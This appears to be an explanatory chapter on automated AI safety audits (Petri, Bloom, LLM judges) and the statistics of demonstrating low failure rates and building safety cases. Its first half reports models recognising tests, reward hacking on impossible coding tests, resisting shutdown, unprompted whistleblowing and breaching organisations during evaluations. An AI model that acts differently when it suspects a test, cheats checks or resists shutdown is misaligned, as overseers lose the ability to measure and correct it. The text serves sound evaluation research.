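Unlike Bloom, which needs a behaviour that somebody has already named, Anthropic's October 2025 tool Petri is meant to find behaviours that nobody was specifically looking for. *Petri* (2025) describes three roles: the auditor, the judge and the target, which is the model being tested. The auditor is a language model that receives a short written scenario, sets up the situation and plays everyone except the target. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. The first release had 36 dimensions and 111 scenarios.

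The auditor writes the target's system prompt, declares some tools and sends a first message. It reads each reply, then writes the next message or makes up the result of a tool call. It can also roll the conversation back. If the target advises the sleepless user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can return to the start, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor has a record of the abandoned attempt. Go-Explore searches for crashes in much the same way.

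Rollback makes the auditor better at finding failures and makes its results harder to read as rates. If a target misbehaves in 5 per cent of attempts and the auditor makes eight independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^8 \approx 34\%$$

Anthropic itself advises against taking Petri's scores in absolute terms, because the average covers many scenarios that were not designed to provoke the behaviour in question. A usual sequence is to find a behaviour with Petri, read the transcripts and then measure the behaviour with Bloom.

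The auditor can fail as well as the target. When Anthropic used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor, it confused itself with the target about 10 per cent of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30 per cent of transcripts. Early auditors gave up after one refusal or pestered the target until it gave in. Meridian Labs therefore has the judge score the audit too, because a broken audit that shows no misbehaviour would otherwise look like a pass. These scores include whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how plausible the scenario looked, and Meridian Labs recommends checking them before trusting the rest.

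People still supply most of the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at writing variations on one that a person had described in detail.

### Judges that favour their own kind

When a Claude model judges a Claude model, both may have learned the same mistakes from similar training, just as two pedestrian detectors can overlook the same child. In a safety test, these shared mistakes would mostly lead to missed failures.

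For the first Petri results, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges. Each target went through all 111 scenarios with each auditor, which gave 555 transcripts per target and, with five judges, 2,775 sets of scores. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but largely agreed with those judges about other developers' models. OpenAI's o4-mini rated transcripts from all targets as less misaligned than the other judges did and tended to give scores of either 1 or 10, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

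These results should be compared with how consistently a single judge scores. In preliminary experiments, the same judge's scores for the same transcript on two occasions had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic calls its evidence of family bias slight, which seems right given that it comes from five judges and one set of scenarios.

Later checks on Claude judges were more reassuring. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested whether judges scored a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. The effect was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another summary of the same card, reports that Anthropic audited Mythos Preview with both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and that the score trends were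 consistent.

Neither check rules out an error shared by the models. Telling the judge who wrote a transcript tests whether it favours a particular name. If the judge and target both treat a risky action as harmless, the judge will pass it whichever name is on the transcript. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same company, and their agreement could also be due to a shared error.

*Skewed Score*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposes a statistical model that estimates such biases alongside the results of a test. A simple version for the average score that judge $j$ gives target $t$ would be

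$$\text{score}_{jt} = \mu + a_j + b_t + c_{jt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how harsh the judge is in general, $b_t$ is how badly the target behaves and $c_{jt}$ is any special treatment of that target by that judge. Here is an invented example, in which higher scores mean worse behaviour:

| | Target from company X | Target from company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from company X | 2 | 4 |
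| Judge from company Y | 3 | 4 |

The judges' scores match for Y's model and differ by a point for X's. Either X's judge is lenient to its own company's model or Y's judge is harsh to a competitor's, and the tester can't tell which from the four numbers. A tester using only X's judge wouldn't notice a problem. Adding judges from other companies exposes such differences, but someone still has to label transcripts by hand to find out which judge is right.

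### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test overestimates its safety. Pedestrian detectors don't have this problem, although they can respond differently to simulated images than to real ones.

Petri's conversations contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages had dates from before the target's training ended. Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. The scenarios could also be suspicious. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files. Some models reported the company to outsiders even when the files showed only that it was pouring clean water into the ocean and wanted to keep this quiet.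 They did so less often than when the files showed real wrongdoing, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that models respond partly to how the story is constructed. Passing or failing such a test may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in real use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, rewrote old ones and introduced a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and requests a new version if it looks unrealistic. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios and the classifier together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3 per cent. This measure counts how often the tested models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so it misses cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't write that down.

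As a side effect of the changes, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because some models overlooked the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and among more routine material. If a target never notices the opportunity, a tester should count the run as invalid rather than as a pass, because it doesn't show whether the target would have resisted.

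### Real resources in coding audits

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the target writes about its suspicions. They show a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask it which is the test. For an audit transcript compared with $N$ real ones,

$$\text{realism win rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the judge takes the audit for real use}}{N}$$

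If the judge can't tell the difference, the rate should be about 50 per cent.

The audits used five scenarios in which the target has to repair code but one test is impossible to pass. The auditor tells the target not to change the tests, so it can "succeed" only by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Kissane and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with ordinary Petri, then again with an auditor that could copy from a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. The average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

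The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, but 50 runs per condition are too few to detect small effects. If about half the runs in each condition involved cheating, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Many audits are also still recognisable at a win rate of 32.8 per cent, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that the situation is real.

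The gain also depends on the scenario. In an audit where the target learns that it will be shut down and can try to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real resources. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the resources raised it only to 19.3 per cent. An impending shutdown looks like a test even when the files are real. Harmful requests made even real conversations look more like tests to the judge. This limits tests of extreme situations, which often matter most for safety, because making them look ordinary may remove what the tester wanted to test.

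The comparison transcripts are another weakness. One set had 25 coding sessions, all from the first author's own work, and the other had 30 mixed conversations. Kissane and colleagues found no comparable improvement for audits by chat, so the 32.8 per cent figure applies only to coding tasks.

### Petri 3.0 and the move to Meridian Labs

Petri's third version made more use of real resources. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside software people use for coding, such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools. The auditor still intercepts most tool calls and makes up the results. This prevents the target from doing damage through those calls, but a made-up result can still reveal to the target that it is being tested.

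Version 3.0 also split the auditor and the target into components that a tester can change independently, and added Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now turns a description of a behaviour into scenarios and scoring dimensions. Petri's auditor then runs the scenarios, and its judge scores the results.

With this release, in May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent so that people in and outside the industry would regard the results as neutral. The company had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that people using open tools must still decide which behaviour is acceptable and whether results from different systems are comparable. The transfer gives other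 people control of the code, but it doesn't correct any bias in the judge models, which still come mostly from the companies whose models need testing.

### Audits in the system cards of late 2026

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. In one such card, Anthropic lists its automated behavioural audit as main evidence on alignment, alongside reports from trial users, monitoring of internal use and a review of the training data. Anthropic uses Petri separately there, to compare its model with other companies' models. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet, based on the audit's scores.

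Two sources of evidence can conflict even when they measure the same property. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic found more stated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 than in its recent predecessors. Petri's results indicated the opposite, but Anthropic was confident that they were wrong.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment to support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Tests of agents can themselves do harm. Anadolu Agency reported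 in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

Evaluation awareness continued to rise in the autumn. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2, released in November, than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and said it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the model's internals.

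cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a more detailed figure from the system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

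cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The effect could be minor. For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes a rise in awareness more to how the model phrased its refusals than to changed reasoning. But without an estimate, the audit's results have a very wide range of possible meanings. Suppose an audit finds serious misbehaviour in 1 per cent of transcripts, both among the 43 per cent that awareness influenced and among the rest. If the model had taken every scenario for real, the true share could in principle lie anywhere between

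$$0.57 \times 1\% \approx 0.6\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.57 \times 1\% + 43\% \approx 44\%$$

Neither extreme is plausible, but the 1 per cent figure alone can't narrow the range. It would help to run the same scenarios in more and less recognisable versions and compare the misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues did this on a small scale, for one kind of cheating and one main target. A developer with records of real use could do it for many more.

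## What failure rate do automated test results support?

A safety requirement often limits how frequently a system may fail, for example to once in 10,000 uses. To check whether a model meets such a limit, testers need to know how their tests relate to real use and how often their oracle is wrong.

A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so chance enters only through the inputs it receives. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines its probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

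$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$, the operational profile, is how often input $x$ occurs in use. The same pedestrian detector can have a higher failure rate in a foggy city than in a sunny one.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning counts as a minor hazard because the pilots look for the signs themselves. The safety analysis allows 4 such failures in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 sign encounters because an average flight passes two signs. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them. Each test of this requirement is therefore a whole encounter with a sign, not a single image.

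### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent tests from the operational profile and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$ if this chance is at most 5 per cent, which requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 tests. Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 requires 14,978 encounters with signs, even though the hazard is minor. For small $p$, the number of tests is approximately $3/p$.

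The confidence level describes the procedure, under which a model whose failure rate is at the limit would pass all 29,956 tests only 5 per cent of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to about 47,400, and the tester should decide whether to allow it before starting. Otherwise a team could keep retraining and retesting until some version passes. If it tried 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent.

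Running 29,956 tests is manageable, since at one minute per simulation they take one computer about three weeks. Making the tests independent is harder. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but those frames might show only a few pedestrians in one kind of weather. The tests also have to reflect real use, whereas SMIRK's 25 scenarios cover the classes of each property regardless of how common those classes are.

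The formula also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only 90 per cent of them, each test reveals a failure with probability $0.9p$, and the tester needs about 33,300 failure-free tests instead of 29,956. This increase is enough only if the oracle misses failures at random. If it never detects one kind of failure, such as a missed child, more tests will not reveal it.

### False alarms and rare failures

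Missed failures have a fairly small effect on the calculation, but false alarms can overwhelm it. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 per cent of uses, and the oracle has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. In 100,000 tests, the expected results are:

| | Oracle flags | Oracle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True passes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

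The oracle flags 1.09 per cent of the tests, nearly 11 times the true failure rate, and only 8.3 per cent of the flags are real. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, the share of tests flagged is

$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test:

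$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this is $0.00089/0.89$, or 0.1 per cent. The correction is exact here because the example gives the oracle's true error rates. In practice, people have to estimate them from labelled tests.

Suppose people confirm that 200 responses are correct, and the oracle flagged 2 of them. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, nearly all the flags would mark real failures, and the model's failure rate would be about 1.1 per cent. At any false-alarm rate above 1.09 per cent, the formula gives a negative failure rate. The data are therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to 11 times the true rate.

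More labels would narrow the range, but too slowly to be practical. Estimating the model's failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points this way would take about 190,000 labelled passes. Without the oracle, people could reach the same precision by labelling about 15,000 randomly sampled tests.

Having people check all 1,089 flagged tests is much more efficient, and would confirm the 90 real failures and remove all the false alarms. The tester could then check a random 3,000 of the tests that the oracle passed. If none of those is a failure, at most about 0.1 per cent of all the passed tests are failures, which allows for up to 99 missed failures. With about 4,100 labels in all, the tester could put the failure rate in these 100,000 tests between 0.09 and 0.19 per cent.

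### Correcting LLM judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the 1978 formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and add a confidence interval that accounts for the limited numbers of test results and human labels. They simulated a judge that recognised 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, and used 200 labels to estimate those rates. Their 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

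They also asked when a judge is worth using at all, given that the same people could label the tests directly. If the judge is right with probability $q$ on both passes and failures, and the number of labels is large, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only if

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time helps if the failure rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. One that is right 99 per cent of the time helps down to a failure rate of about 1 per cent. When failures are rare, the judge's error rate has to be roughly as low as the failure rate for the judge to help. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition for helping. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

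Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar result for certification, which means showing that the failure rate is below a set limit. Their test uses human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and makes the limit on flagged answers stricter when those estimates are uncertain. They derive a condition under which this test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good model. With the 0.1 per cent failure rate above and a limit close to it, the judge is far from meeting the condition, because the left side of their inequality is 0.79 and would have to exceed the right side, which is about 10. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the judge would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.07 per cent. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures.

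The correction is more useful for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviewers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct the estimated share of similar pairs, which, as the paper notes, assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704. With three errors in 94, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. That is tolerable if a large share of pairs is similar, but useless for finding a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

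*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for later versions of the model, which saves labels, can distort the corrected failure rate. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

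Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two models. $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, so the judge was nearly useless for Gemma 3. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same correction for both.

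When failures are rare, even a small change in a good judge's false-alarm rate can distort the corrected failure rate. Suppose a new version of the model still fails in 0.1 per cent of uses, but its longer answers raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Using the old error rates, the tester would get a corrected failure rate of 0.66 per cent and conclude that the new version failed more than six times as often. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9 per cent, the corrected failure rate would be slightly below zero.

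### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many machine predictions without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction and subtract the average error measured on the labelled examples. For $N$ tests with the judge's verdicts only and $n$ tests that people have labelled too, the estimate is

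$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the judge reports a failure and $y$ is 1 if people find one. The 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each $\hat\sigma^2$ is a variance. Because $N$ is large, the width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary.

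Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 30 per cent of conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. With 100,000 judged conversations and 1,000 labels, the interval is about ±1.6 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 for the labels alone. Reaching ±1.6 with labels alone would take more than 3,000. The method could therefore help estimate elicitation rates like Bloom's, but it would need far more hand-scored transcripts than the 40 that Bloom's developers scored.

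For the 0.1 per cent failure rate, the method gives a wider interval than the labels alone. With 2,000 labels, the interval is roughly ±0.44 points instead of ±0.14, because the judge makes about ten times as many errors as the model does. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions. In this example, the best weight is about 0.08, and the interval is then only about 4 per cent narrower than with labels alone.

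The labelled tests must also contain the usual share of failures. Labelling a set in which half the responses are failures is a quick way to measure sensitivity, but it would make the oracle in the table appear to underestimate the failure rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. The plain version of the method would then put the failure rate at 5.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it avoids this error by using the error rates on failures and passes separately.

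In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range based on the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with methods that treat all tests alike. Grouping the tests by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the default range is a 75 per cent interval, which can easily exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random variation, and a safety case would need to show that this bias doesn't make the model look safer than it is.

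### From generated tests to a rate in use

The share of generated tests that fail isn't a failure rate in use, because generators and selection methods favour difficult inputs, which is also why DeepGini's selections gave such poor accuracy estimates. If the tester knows how common each type of situation is, the results can be reweighted:

$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real use that belongs to type $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the failure rate within that type.

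Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests. Of these, 500 are of a type that occurs once in 10,000 uses, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry in low sun, and 20 of them fail. The other 500 are ordinary situations, and none fails.

| Type | Tests | Failures | Share of real use | Failures per million uses | 95% upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 500 | 20 | 0.01% | 4 | about 6 |
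| Ordinary | 500 | 0 | 99.99% | 0 | about 6,000 |

Without reweighting, 20 failures in 1,000 tests would imply 20,000 failures per million uses. After reweighting, the rare type adds only 4. The tests do not support reporting 4 per million as the model's failure rate, because 500 ordinary tests without a failure still allow for a rate of up to 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 per million, in ordinary situations. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from these ordinary tests. Lowering that limit to 4 per million would take about 749,000 ordinary tests without a failure.

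The weights need evidence too. If low sun and lorries coincide once in 1,000 uses instead of once in 10,000, the rare type adds 40 failures per million uses rather than 4. To claim that a situation occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, a team that has never recorded it needs about 30,000 independent recorded uses. The 500 rare tests must also be typical of their type. If a search chose the worst positions of the lorry, the 4 per cent failure rate applies only to those positions.

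### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual tests. The generator draws test $x$ with probability $q(x)$, although it occurs in use with probability $p(x)$, and each failure counts in proportion to the ratio:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the example, rare situations make up half the tests but 0.01 per cent of real use, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. Twenty failures in 1,000 tests then give a failure rate of $20 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or 4 per million, as before. Observing 20 such failures in ordinary use would take about 5 million uses. Dense reinforcement learning relies on such a correction for its large speed-ups.

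The method works only if the generator can produce every kind of failure that occurs in use. Suppose one user in 1,000 meets a pedestrian in a wheelchair, the detector always misses such pedestrians, and the generator cannot produce wheelchairs. The true failure rate is then at least 1,000 per million, but the estimate stays at 4 per million, and running more tests only narrows the interval around that incorrect estimate.

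A generator that produces the situation very rarely can be almost as misleading. If it draws a wheelchair once in a million tests, each failure involving a wheelchair has a weight of 1,000. A run of 1,000 tests will nearly always contain no such failures and look reassuring. If one does appear, it adds 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the tests directly from the operational profile. This limits each test's weight to 10, so a single failure can't dominate the result. But the tests can still miss a rare failure. A hundred tests from the profile have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a situation that occurs once in 1,000 uses, and no chance of including a wheelchair if the profile comes from a simulator without them.

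### Rates too low to test

Even perfect tests and a perfect oracle cannot, in practice, show that a system meets a very low failure rate limit. Civil aviation commonly requires a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula for failure-free tests, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

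In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers fix faults. These models seem even less suitable for a trained network, because retraining can introduce new errors anywhere.

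Redundancy doesn't remove the limit either. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. If the second detector also misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians the first one misses, that rate rises to once in a million. The tester would have to show that shared misses are rarer than once in a million, which again takes millions of tests. Butler and Finelli identify independent failure as the key assumption behind using separately written versions of a program.

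Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence, including models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice, could make up for the limits of testing. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but that these claims are still not strong enough. Standards have not fully resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. Another part of the standard, however, states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

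These results limit claims about extremely rare failures, such as a claim that the whole SMIRK system almost never kills anyone. The requirement that its detector miss at most 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians, however, is easy to check by testing.

### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on earlier evidence, and update it with test results. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below $p$ after $n$ failure-free tests is

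$$1 - (1-p)^{n+1}$$

The tester needs 29,955 failure-free tests to reach a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, one fewer than before. Reducing the number further requires a more optimistic prior. A prior equivalent to 20,000 failure-free tests would leave about 10,000 to run, but somebody has to justify it, and results from an earlier version of the network are weak evidence if retraining changed its behaviour.

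Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider a case where an expert provides only a claim and a level of confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and says nothing about the other 1 per cent. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the probability that the next use fails could be as high as

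$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 1\%$$

The expert's small doubt therefore contributes about 100 times as much risk as the claimed failure rate. Failure-free tests greatly reduce this risk, because a system that fails often would soon fail a test. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the worst case drops to about 1.04 in 10,000.

On their own, 1,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of only about 30 failures in 10,000, so most of the stronger claim comes from the expert. If the expert were overconfident and the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the system would still pass all 1,000 tests 74 per cent of the time. A Bayesian calculation combines the test results and the expert's opinion consistently and shows how much the claim depends on that opinion, but it can't supply missing evidence for the opinion.

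### Estimates by situation

A single failure rate can also hide a dangerous weakness in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a Bayesian method that divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, estimates performance in each, and combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. The method is intended for data from real operation, including data from models that run without controlling the vehicle.

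CUBICS expresses each estimate as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the model succeeds $r$ times and fails $s$ times in a situation, then

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

By default, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50 per cent.

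Herd and colleagues applied this to a YOLOv12 object detector and the BDD100K collection of road images. The following results are for pedestrians:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

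The overall detection rate of 65 per cent is a poor guide to performance in fog at dawn or dusk, however precise it looks. Herd and colleagues list this among the situations where performance seems adequate but the data are too few. That description is too generous, because the detector found only 5 of 22 pedestrians, and the 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 45 per cent is well below the overall rate. The 22 cases may not be independent, because the method counts each pedestrian separately and several may appear in one image. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use the detector in such fog until somebody has collected more data.

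Combining the estimates for each situation gives 65.3 per cent for pedestrians, the same as the simple overall estimate but with 21 times the uncertainty. The averages match because the study took the frequency of each situation from the same images. A team would need frequencies from the place where the car will drive. But even if fog at dawn or dusk made up 5 per cent of encounters, the average would fall only to about 63 per cent, so the separate estimates are more informative than the combined one.

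The method depends on correct labels for the situations. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the foggy group, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because that group had so little data. Failures may also cluster within a situation, for example among pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and the average for that situation would not show this.

Testing more narrowly defined situations reveals more of these weaknesses but requires much more data. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 separately for each of SMIRK's 2,430 scenario combinations would take nearly 73 million failure-free tests, or about 138 years on one computer at one minute per test. In practice, a team can require such a low rate for only a few broad situations. A few dozen tests are enough, however, to reveal a drop as large as the one in fog.

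## How do automated tests enter a safety argument?

A measured failure rate shows little about safety until somebody explains which hazard it limits and why the tests resemble real use. A safety case provides that explanation. It contains claims, such as "the detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres", and evidence, such as test results or inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, including the conditions under which it holds.

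Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top. Engineers split it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Other symbols record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for how a claim was split. Another symbol marks claims that nobody has supported yet, so a reviewer can find the gaps.

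### The six stages of AMLAS

The SMIRK team built their safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes what a team should do at each stage and gives a template for the matching part of the argument. The table shows how the SMIRK team applied the six stages.

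| Stage | What the team has to show | In the SMIRK case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements follow from the hazards of the whole system | Two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Six requirements on performance and four on robustness |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes |
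| 4. Learning | The choice of model and the training were suitable | A standard detection network and a log of the training decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data it has never met | Figures and shapes held back from development |
| 6. Deployment | The whole system is still safe with the model installed | 38 driving scenarios, each repeated with random changes |

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the model fails in heavy rain, the team may have to collect more data or change the requirements.

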